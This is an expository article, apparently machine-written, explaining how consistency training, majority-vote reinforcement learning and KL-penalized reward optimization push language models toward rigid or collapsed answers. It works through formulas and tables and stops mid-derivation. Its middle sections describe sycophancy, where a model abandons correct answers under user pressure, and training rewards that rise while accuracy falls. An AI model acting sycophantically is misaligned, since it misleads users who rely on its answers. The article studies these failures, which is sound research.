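# How training language models for consistency can make them uniform and rigid

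## What consistency means and how models are trained for it

In research on language models, consistency means giving the same or compatible answers when nothing relevant to the question has changed. A chatbot that names NBC as the first broadcaster of *Seinfeld* under one wording of a question and ABC under another is inconsistent, and at least one of its answers is wrong. Developers try to train this variation away because a person who asks a model about a drug dose or a contract usually asks once and never sees the answer another wording would have produced. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses the term consistency training for any procedure that encourages similar outputs across related inputs or sampling procedures without labelled target answers.

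Some variation is worth keeping. A request for a story has many good replies, an uncertain forecast allows for more than one outcome, and a model that receives new evidence should change its answer. Whether a training method preserves this variation depends on which outputs it compares and how it measures the difference between them.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each position how likely every possible next token is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a text $x$ of $T$ tokens as a product of these steps:

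$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over many possible answers. The software generates text by sampling, which means it draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a value below 1 widens the top option's lead and a value above 1 narrows it. For example, if a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, these become about 78, 20 and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19% at a temperature of 2.

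Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. In the example it is 1.30 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.86 bits at 0.5. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports entropy per token, averaged over responses, which can be high even when a model gives the same answer in many different wordings. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measure the variety of the answers themselves in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, by grouping responses that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups.

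The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, and it depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is 0.13 bits from the distribution at temperature 0.5 to the original, and 0.18 bits in the opposite direction. Developers use it to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself and to compare a model's answers under two versions of a question.

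A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Lowering the temperature makes a well-calibrated model overconfident, because it raises the probability of the model's top answer without making that answer any more likely to be correct.

### How training changes the distribution

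A language model first learns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose such as following instructions. Training on an example makes the model more likely to produce the text in it and less likely to produce other text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. They first fine-tuned the model on responses that hired labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked alternative responses from the model, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a labeler would prefer. Finally, the team sampled responses to about 31,000 further prompts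 and adjusted the model to make responses with high reward-model scores more probable. Labelers preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Left to itself, the last step could push a model a long way from ordinary text in pursuit of reward. The usual remedy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in simplified form, is to subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

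$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a sampled response, and $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi_\theta$ is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

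*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a way to do reinforcement learning on a language model that takes less computation than the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For example, if three of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the average is 0.375. Training then makes the three correct answers more probable and the other five less probable. If all eight get the same reward, the rewards have no effect on the update. GRPO works the same way whether the reward comes from a reward model, a program that checks the solution, or mere agreement with the rest of the group.

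### Four kinds of consistency

Researchers have no agreed definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions that cover different aspects of behaviour and sometimes contradict one another. Some concern logic, such as the requirement that a model that calls a statement true should call its negation false. For training, it is more useful to distinguish types of consistency by what changes between two answers. Four common cases are changes in the random draw, the wording of the prompt, an irrelevant cue, and the stage of a conversation.

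The simplest case is consistency across repeated samples of the same prompt. Raj and colleagues used a question about what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds. If one sample says that nothing much happens and the next says that a melon grows in the stomach, training should remove that variation. But a second sample ought to differ from the first when a user asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, an illustrative GPT-3 prompt from Ouyang and colleagues. In the prompts they collected from users, text generation made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, against 15% for the two kinds of question answering together. Even for factual questions, Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is, because the model then samples tokens it would normally avoid.

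Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard measure of consistency across wordings in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as which network first aired a series, and counted how often a model filled the gap with the same answer in two patterns for the same relation. The best model they tested, a version of Google's BERT, did so for 61.1% of pairs, even though it could choose only from a list of plausible answers. They left relations with several right answers out of the score, since a model can correctly say that Greece borders Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another.

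Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% probability under two wordings of a question, and 60% is the right probability. The model has distribution-level invariance, meaning that its probabilities are the same under both wordings. Yet if one answer is drawn under each wording, the two will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who requires sample-level agreement, meaning identical drawn answers, will penalize this model, and the model can avoid the penalty only by becoming more certain than the evidence justifies. Training should remove differences in probability between wordings but preserve the variation in drawn answers.

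Consistency across wordings also differs from accuracy. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) measures the chance that a model's answers to two wordings of a problem are both right or both wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can score differently on this measure. A model that gets either every wording of a given problem right or every wording wrong scores 1, while a model that gets each problem right under four wordings out of five scores 0.68. Whether consistency and accuracy are correlated seems to depend on the questions. Elazar and colleagues found correlations between 0.67 and 0.82, while Raj and colleagues found none on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A plausible reason is that a model answers consistently both on facts that its training text states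 often and on popular misconceptions.

The cue that researchers have studied most is the user's own opinion. The greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 7, even if the user says it is probably 14. A model that changes its answer to agree with the user is sycophantic, and training should remove this variation. The right behavior is less clear on questions where people disagree. Two parents who ask whether a single-sex school is a good idea, and who have said what they value in a school, may reasonably get different advice, because their stated views are information about them. The same remark can be an irrelevant cue for one question and useful information for another. In one training example, Africa and Mani add to a question about a small emergency fund the remark that the user is willing to take significant risks, and train the model to answer as if the remark were absent. That may well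 be right for an emergency fund, but on a question about long-term investments the model would be ignoring something an adviser needs to know.

Before attributing a changed answer to a cue, researchers have to rule out chance and wording. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports ten runs on the same 100 questions. The rates at which answers changed after a user stated a false belief mostly varied little between runs. To account for wording, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares several kinds of social pressure, each phrased in several ways, on five models that take images as well as text. The spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between phrasings of the same kind. So the pressure has an effect of its own, but wording also accounts for a good part of the variation. The ratio is rough because only 23 of the 136 items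 were shown to all five models.

In a conversation, a user may object to a correct answer without giving a reason. A model that then drops the answer shows unsupported yielding. Repetition seems to make agreement with the user more likely. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models gave up known answers more often when the wrong opinion came over several rounds than in one. The study counts a question as lost if any one of the wrong opinions succeeds, so its rates describe the most effective wrong opinion, not the average one.

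Users need a model to make other changes across turns. Srikanth and colleagues use problems in which a new fact bears on an earlier conclusion. In one, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike. The new fact is that the ball falls in the gutter. This should weaken the conclusion, and by the same amount if the fact is worded differently, so a single problem requires both change and stability.

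### Drift, rigidity and mode collapse

Drift occurs when a model changes its answer or probability even though nothing relevant to the question has changed. Rigidity occurs when a model fails to change its answer or probability after relevant evidence arrives, and researchers call such a model dogmatic. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though others are also valid or still probable.

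An invented example shows how these can differ. The question is whether a new bridge will open by June. A fair probability is 60% on the existing evidence and 15% after news that the main contractor has gone bankrupt.

| Hypothetical model | Question as first asked | Same question, reworded | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Drifting | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Rigid | 60% | 60% | 60% |
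| Collapsed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Drifting and rigid | 60% | 35% | 60% |

The rigid model still gives varied answers, with about six in ten samples being "yes" both before and after the bankruptcy. The collapsed model gives the same answer every time but reverses it after the news. Measuring only the entropy of the answers would therefore favor the rigid model, while measuring only whether they changed after the news would favor the collapsed one. The last row matters most for training. A method that removed all the drift from that model and did nothing else could leave it rigid at 60%, with a perfect consistency score but no better response to the bankruptcy than before.

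### The general consistency loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Africa and Mani write the loss behind consistency training in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x, \tau_1, \tau_2}\big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x, \tau_1),\, f_\theta(x, \tau_2)\big) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two circumstances under which the model handles it, such as two random draws, two wordings, or the prompt with and without a user's opinion. The function $f_\theta$ gives whatever the developer chooses to compare, which may be the text of the answer, the probabilities over answers, or the activity inside the network, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The distance $d$ is zero when the two results are identical and grows as they become more different. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and pairs of circumstances.

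Elazar and colleagues' training method is one instance of this formula. The circumstances are two sentence patterns for the same fact, $f_\theta$ gives the probabilities over candidate answers, and $d$ is the KL divergence summed in both directions. This trains for distribution-level invariance, so it does not penalize an honest 60% forecast that is the same for both patterns. If $f_\theta$ instead gives sampled answers and $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the formula does penalize that forecast, because the two samples can differ.

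The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model can bring the loss to zero by giving the same output for every input. It also has no term for evidence, so the developer has to decide which differences between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are irrelevant. If the developer mistakenly treats a relevant difference as irrelevant, the loss rewards the model for ignoring it.

Many methods have the same aim but don't compute this loss. They have the model generate answers, select or revise one, and fine-tune the model on the result, which is called a pseudo-label because the model itself produced it. In a version that Africa and Mani tested, the model writes three answers and is fine-tuned on the one to which it already assigned the highest average log-probability per token.

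### Where the methods came from

Consistency training grew out of attempts to teach classifiers with few labelled examples. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, proposed a penalty that needs no labels and makes a network's behaviour robust to random noise inside it. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through a network several times, with random changes to the image or the network, and penalized differences between the predictions. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 5.44% to 0.76%. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016) describes a similar scheme with two passes.

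For text, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, made paraphrases by translating sentences into French and back. With 20 labelled film reviews, their classifier reached an error rate of 4.2%, better than the best earlier model, which was trained on 25,000. Gains of this size are partly due to weak baselines. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, reimplemented a method whose inventors had reported that it cut image-classification errors from 34.85% to 12.36%. Compared with a carefully tuned baseline, it cut errors from 20.26% to 16.37%, a smaller but still useful improvement.

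Sajjadi and colleagues justified their loss on the grounds that each image belongs to only one class, so a handwritten 7 is still a 7 after cropping. Elazar and colleagues applied this reasoning to factual statements in 2021. It holds for questions with one right answer but not for stories or forecasts, which a general-purpose language model has to handle with the same parameters it uses for factual questions.

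Another line of work used agreement among a model's answers without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning on a problem 40 times and took the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting requires a fixed set of possible answers. It also requires varied samples, because 40 samples with the same reasoning would give the same answer as one. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability did not help (74.1%), which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of poor calibration. Later researchers used the vote as a training reward to teach models to produce the majority answer directly.

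RLHF trains a model to produce responses that a reward model predicts people would prefer. Its designers did not intend it as a consistency objective, and the reward has no term for whether two samples agree. It can still make samples more alike, because when one kind of response keeps earning the highest score, training raises its probability. Which kind scores highest depends on who does the scoring. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they leave open how such models behave on questions people disagree about.

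## Theory: why rewarding agreement alone favours a single answer

An honest forecast and a fixed answer score equally well under a consistency loss on probabilities, but the fixed answer scores higher when the reward is for matching samples. Repeated training on such a reward can lead a model to give only one answer, even when that answer is wrong.

### Comparing probabilities across wordings

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, use the same kind of two-way KL loss as Elazar and colleagues to train a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. If $p$ is the model's distribution over "yes" and "no" for one wording of a question, and $p'$ is its distribution for a paraphrase, the loss is

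$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)\big]$$

The loss is zero for any model whose probabilities don't depend on how the question is worded. A model can meet this condition by interpreting the image and the question correctly, or by giving the same probabilities for every image and question.

The loss does little to determine which answers a model gives. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to give each question one fixed answer under all its wordings. All of them have zero loss, but only one is right on all ten questions. Another is the constant solution, which answers "yes" to everything.

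Since the loss does not distinguish between these models, the outcome depends on which of them training reaches most easily. The constant solution is often easy to reach, because a single adjustment that raises the score of "yes" on every input moves the model toward it. Suppose a model's log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no") are 1 under one wording and −1 under another. The probabilities are 73% and 27%, and the loss is 0.46 with natural logarithms. Adding 5 to the log-odds under both wordings raises the probabilities to 99.8% and 98.2%, and the loss drops to 0.016. The change in wording still shifts the log-odds by 2, so the loss has fallen only because two probabilities near 100% cannot differ much.

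When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained their model on this loss alone, it came to answer "Yes" to every question. They then added a second term that penalizes wrong answers. That term requires labels, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Comparing sampled answers

Samples from an honest forecast often disagree, as with the 60% chance of rain. If a model rightly gives "yes" a probability of 70%, two of its answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), against 100% for a model that always says "yes", so a reward for agreement pays the overconfident model more. For a model that gives "yes" a probability of $q$, the chance of agreement is

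$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 1 - 2q(1-q)$$

When a question has two possible answers, the chance that two independently sampled answers agree is lowest when each has a probability of 50%, and it rises as either probability approaches 100%. Rewarding agreement therefore makes the model's more likely answer even more likely. With more than two possible answers, the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities, which reaches 1 only when a single answer has all the probability.

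A proper scoring rule behaves differently. It is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower scores are better. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of $q$ has an expected score of

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

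This is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The table compares the three measures for models that give the same probability under both wordings.

| Probability given to "yes" | Paraphrase loss | Chance that two samples agree | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0 | 58% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0 | 82% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.30 |

Of the three measures, only the Brier score ranks the 70% forecast best, which it can do because it uses the outcome. Developers who have outcomes to train on can build objectives from such scores. The top row is the most worrying for agreement rewards, because a model that is certain of the less likely answer receives the maximum reward.

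Giving the same answer every time can be the right choice. If a user wants a single best guess, a model that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time, while one that samples its answer from a 70/30 distribution is right only 58% of the time. For this reason, voting over many samples raises accuracy, and training a model to produce the winning answer can too. But a model that always gives one answer no longer shows, in its probabilities or in the spread of its samples, that the question was uncertain.

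### The majority-vote update

The most common reward for agreement comes from voting. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers an unlabelled problem several times. Each answer that matches the most frequent one gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Researchers call the most frequent answer the majority even when it has less than half the votes.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this reward discards most of the information in the samples. If five of eight samples give the same answer, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The rewards are the same whether the other three agree on a second answer, which would make it a serious alternative, or each give a different one.

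He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when training repeats this step. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They start from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. With the rewards $r(y)$ held fixed, the objective can take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

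where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Only the last divergence depends on the model $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model for these rewards. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the round, its probability afterwards is

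$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

For example, suppose the majority answer has a probability of 0.4 and $\beta$ is 1. The multiplier is then about 2.72, and $p'$ is 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.6), or about 0.64. A second round raises it to 0.83 and a third to 0.93. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, as a piece of independent evidence would, even though the samples reflect only the model's own earlier preference and add no new information about the problem.

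A larger $\beta$ slows this process. At $\beta = 5$, the first round raises the probability only from 0.40 to 0.45. The probability still keeps rising in later rounds, because in this calculation each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. If developers kept the original model as the reference throughout, and the majority answer stayed the same, the best model would be the same in every round, and the probability would stop at 0.64 for $\beta = 1$. Keeping the original reference helps only if $\beta$ is large enough, since at $\beta = 0.1$ the probability would still reach 0.9999.

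These figures also assume that training in each round continues until the model reaches $\pi^*$. In practice, developers usually take one gradient step and then draw new samples. He and colleagues represent this with a step efficiency, the fraction of the way to $\pi^*$ that the model moves. With an efficiency of 0.1, the first step raises the probability from 0.40 to about 0.42.

### Convergence to the first majority

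He and colleagues prove a theorem about repeating this update under two assumptions: the same answer wins the vote in every round (a stable majority), and every round raises that answer's probability (effective learning). Under these assumptions, the probability of the first majority answer converges to 1. The responses that end in that answer keep their original proportions relative to one another. In theory, then, a model could still reason about a problem in several ways but always reach the same conclusion.

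Convergence is geometric, so each round removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining gap. With full optimization, the fraction left after each round approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 37% for $\beta = 1$. With a step efficiency of 0.1, it would be about 94%.

The second assumption is too weak as stated in the theorem. A probability that goes from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on rises in every round but never passes 0.6. The proof in the paper's appendix fixes this by requiring the step efficiency to stay above some fixed positive number. He and colleagues tested the theorem by training on four mathematics problems one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with 7 to 15% of the samples and had 98.5 to 99.8% after 50 steps, and none lost its lead. This is good support for the theorem when training on a single problem, but votes in ordinary training are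 much smaller (He and colleagues use eight samples) and therefore noisier.

They also sketch an extension to rewards for low entropy or high probability, though a full proof would need further technical conditions. These rewards are also larger for responses that the model already favours, so making those responses more likely maintains or widens their advantage.

The theorem holds even when the initial majority answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%. Each update shrinks the probabilities of both losing answers by the same factor, so the right answer always keeps 35/60 of the probability not held by the majority answer. With $\beta = 1$ and full optimization, the right answer's probability falls from 35% to 21%, 10% and 4% over three rounds. The chance that at least one of eight samples is right (pass@8) falls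 from 97% to 28%. The proportion of samples that earn the reward rises from 40% to 93%, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. Once all the samples in a group agree, GRPO makes no further update from this reward, so the reward cannot restore the right answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and earns the full majority reward on all of them. Like the paraphrase loss, the majority reward does not penalise this constant solution.

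### When the first majority is right, and when it lasts

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the answer that would win a vote with unlimited samples from the model and the answer that wins a particular vote. For a question with two possible answers, the unlimited vote is right if each sample has more than a 50% chance of being right, and wrong if the chance is below 50%.

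Taking more samples brings a majority vote closer to the result that unlimited samples would give. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of five picks the right answer 68% of the time, a vote of nine 73%, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each sample has a 40% chance, the same three votes are right 32%, 27% and about 2% of the time. Larger votes therefore reduce sampling error but do not correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. On questions where the model tends to be wrong, they also make it less likely that the right answer wins by chance and is rewarded.

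*PowerFlow* (2026) derives a stable majority instead of assuming one, by using the reward that each answer would earn on average over all possible votes. The most probable answer wins more votes than any rival, so its average reward is higher and its lead grows. If every answer starts with a nonzero probability and one is the most probable, the model converges to that answer. This result also assumes full optimization in each round, with the previous model as the reference.

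Actual votes are random, and when two answers start close together, a few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. In their example, a question has ten options, two of them close leaders, and eight answers per vote, and the runner-up wins in 30% of simulated runs. When each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the initial gap. This noise grows with the square root of the step size, so steps a quarter of the size would cut that chance from 30% to about 15%.

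So the theorem describes what happens when one answer starts out clearly more likely than the others. When the leading answers start out about equally likely, chance partly decides which one the model settles on. This hardly weakens the case against rewarding agreement, because chance plays its part early in training, and the model ends up assigning the chosen answer as much probability as if it had been clearly the most likely from the start.

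### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, which here means any term in the training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, ask how strong such a term has to be. They consider one problem with $n$ possible answers and reward each answer by the probability $p_i$ that another sample agrees with it. The exploration term pulls the model toward the uniform policy, which gives every answer a probability of $1/n$, and a coefficient $c$ sets its strength. Training then changes the score of answer $i$ at the rate

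$$p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

The first part raises answers that get more agreement than the average sample and lowers the rest. The second part raises answers with a probability below $1/n$ and lowers those above it.

The balance is easiest to see when one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others are equal. The leader then gains on the others as long as

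$$c < \frac{n}{n-1}\, M(1-M)$$

and loses ground when $c$ is larger. The right-hand side is $1/n$ when the leader is barely ahead, rises to its maximum of $n/(4(n-1))$ when the leader has half of the probability, and then falls toward zero. Those two values are the thresholds. If $c$ is below $1/n$, only states with one dominant answer are stable. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, only the uniform policy is stable. Between the thresholds both kinds of state are stable, and the starting point decides where the model ends.

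For ten answers the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.278. The next table follows a single leader with nine equal rivals.

| Coefficient $c$ | Where the leading answer ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 76% if it starts above 24%, and 10% (level with the rest) if it starts below |
| 0.3 | 10% |

Preventing a model from concentrating its probability on one answer therefore takes a smaller coefficient than reversing that concentration. A coefficient just above 0.1 is enough to keep a nearly uniform model from concentrating, but once the leading answer has half of the probability, $c$ must exceed 0.278 to reverse it. At that point the leading answer's probability drops abruptly from 50% to 10%, because no stable state lies in between.

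The formula also matters for calibration, because the final probability of the leading answer depends on $c$ and $n$ and hardly at all on its initial probability. With ten answers and $c = 0.05$, a leader that starts at 20% and one that starts at 99% both end at 95%. This smoothing stops the model from becoming completely certain, but it replaces the model's original confidence with a level that the developer has set, usually without knowing it.

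Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes how quickly collapse occurs in this model but not whether it occurs. Lowering the learning rate, also a common remedy, does not move the thresholds when exploration is part of the loss. Changing the type of reward does move them. For the majority reward with ten answers and votes of 16, Hwang and Hwang compute thresholds of 0.363 and 0.766, against 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward with groups of the same size. A coefficient that works for one reward can therefore be far too small for another. The majority-reward figures come from exact sums for the case of one leader and equal rivals, without the general proof that supports $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$.

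A bonus for rare answers stops the leading answer from taking over only if the bonus is large enough. Suppose each sample receives a reward of 1 if it gives the majority answer, plus a bonus of $c_b$ times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group. Near collapse, a typical mixed group of $G$ samples has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The sample with the different answer gets no majority reward, but its bonus is larger by $c_b \log(G-1)$. Its total reward is therefore higher only if $c_b$ exceeds $1/\log(G-1)$, which is about 0.51 for groups of eight.

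Standard GRPO complicates this because it also divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. In a group of eight with one dissenter, the standard deviation of the majority rewards is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples them. A developer who adds the bonus after the division needs a coefficient of about 1.55 to rescue a model near collapse. Hwang and Hwang show that the same bonus with the same coefficient can prevent collapse or fail to, depending on this detail of the code.

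### Why a correct minority answer cannot win

None of these forms of exploration uses information about which answer is right. They treat all answers alike, so if two answers swapped probabilities, their future paths would swap too. Hwang and Hwang prove that under such a rule the answers never change order by probability. For a less probable answer to overtake a more probable one, the two would first have to become equally probable. But equally probable answers get identical updates, so they would stay equal from then on. The equations also determine past probabilities from present ones, so the two answers would have to have been equal from the start, which means that answers that start unequal can't become equal.

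Exploration can keep the model producing the correct answer occasionally. In the example with ten answers and $c = 0.05$, each of the nine minority answers ends with a probability of about 0.5%, so each has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples. At $c = 0.2$, if the model commits to an answer at all, each minority answer keeps a probability of 2.6% and has a 57% chance of appearing. Without exploration, both probabilities are zero. Exploration is therefore useful if something else, such as a program that checks solutions, can pick the right answer out of the samples, but a vote will still choose the wrong one.

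Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as labels or a verifier. Drawing more samples, raising the temperature or rewarding variety does not provide that signal.

### Problems that share parameters

The argument about order holds for the average update on one problem in isolation. In a real network, all problems share the same parameters, so training on one changes the answers to others. Hwang, Park and colleagues show that this can change which of two close leading answers wins. An update that lowers the probability of the trailing answers also lowers that of whichever leader shares more parameters with them, and this alone can let the runner-up win.

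He et al. found that training could reinforce wrong answers on the problems it used while correcting wrong answers on others. A theory in which the model's answers to each problem only move toward the initial majority answer for that problem cannot explain this. One plausible explanation is that training made the model give its most likely answer more often on problems in general, which helps wherever that answer is right.

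Sharing can also make things much worse. The single-problem theory predicts that each problem ends at its own majority answer, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation in a model of $N$ problems with two possible answers each. The log-odds of problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

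where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. In a language model, $v$ could be a general bias toward short answers or toward a particular number. Each $u_i$ receives only its own problem's share of the training signal, $1/N$ of the total, while $v$ collects the signal from every problem. With more problems, each one therefore takes longer to settle on its own answer, and a small shared bias has more time to grow and sweep them all to the same side.

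This leads to a critical number of problems. With votes of three, the average update to a problem's own log-odds is proportional to $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of its leading answer. $F$ peaks at $F^*$ when $p$ is about 0.79. Below that probability the problems jointly amplify a shared bias, and above it they damp it. In Ding's simulations, collapse to one common answer began when $\lambda^2 N \log(F^*/F)$ reached about 2.6, where $F$ is its value at the start of training. If the leading answers start at 62%, the critical number is about 500 problems when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 130 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. The prediction fits He and colleagues' observation that training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

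Ding also identifies a protective form of sharing, in which becoming more certain on one problem helps the model settle on the separate answers to others. This can outweigh the harmful form, so adding problems doesn't always increase the risk of collapse. Ding measured both effects in a small network before training. The measurements correctly ranked the runs by that risk but underestimated how often collapse happened, partly because the protective effect faded as the network learned.

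## Theory: why preference training and reward maximization reduce variety

Training on a reward model's score or a check of the final answer can leave a model with one answer where it used to have several, even though neither rewards agreement between samples. The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, which He and colleagues used for the majority vote, applies to any reward and explains much of this loss.

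### The optimum under a KL penalty

The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the model's own responses, so they combine into one term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum over all responses, $Z$, gives the optimum from He and colleagues' calculation, now for any reward:

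$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

In a comparison of two answers, $Z$ cancels:

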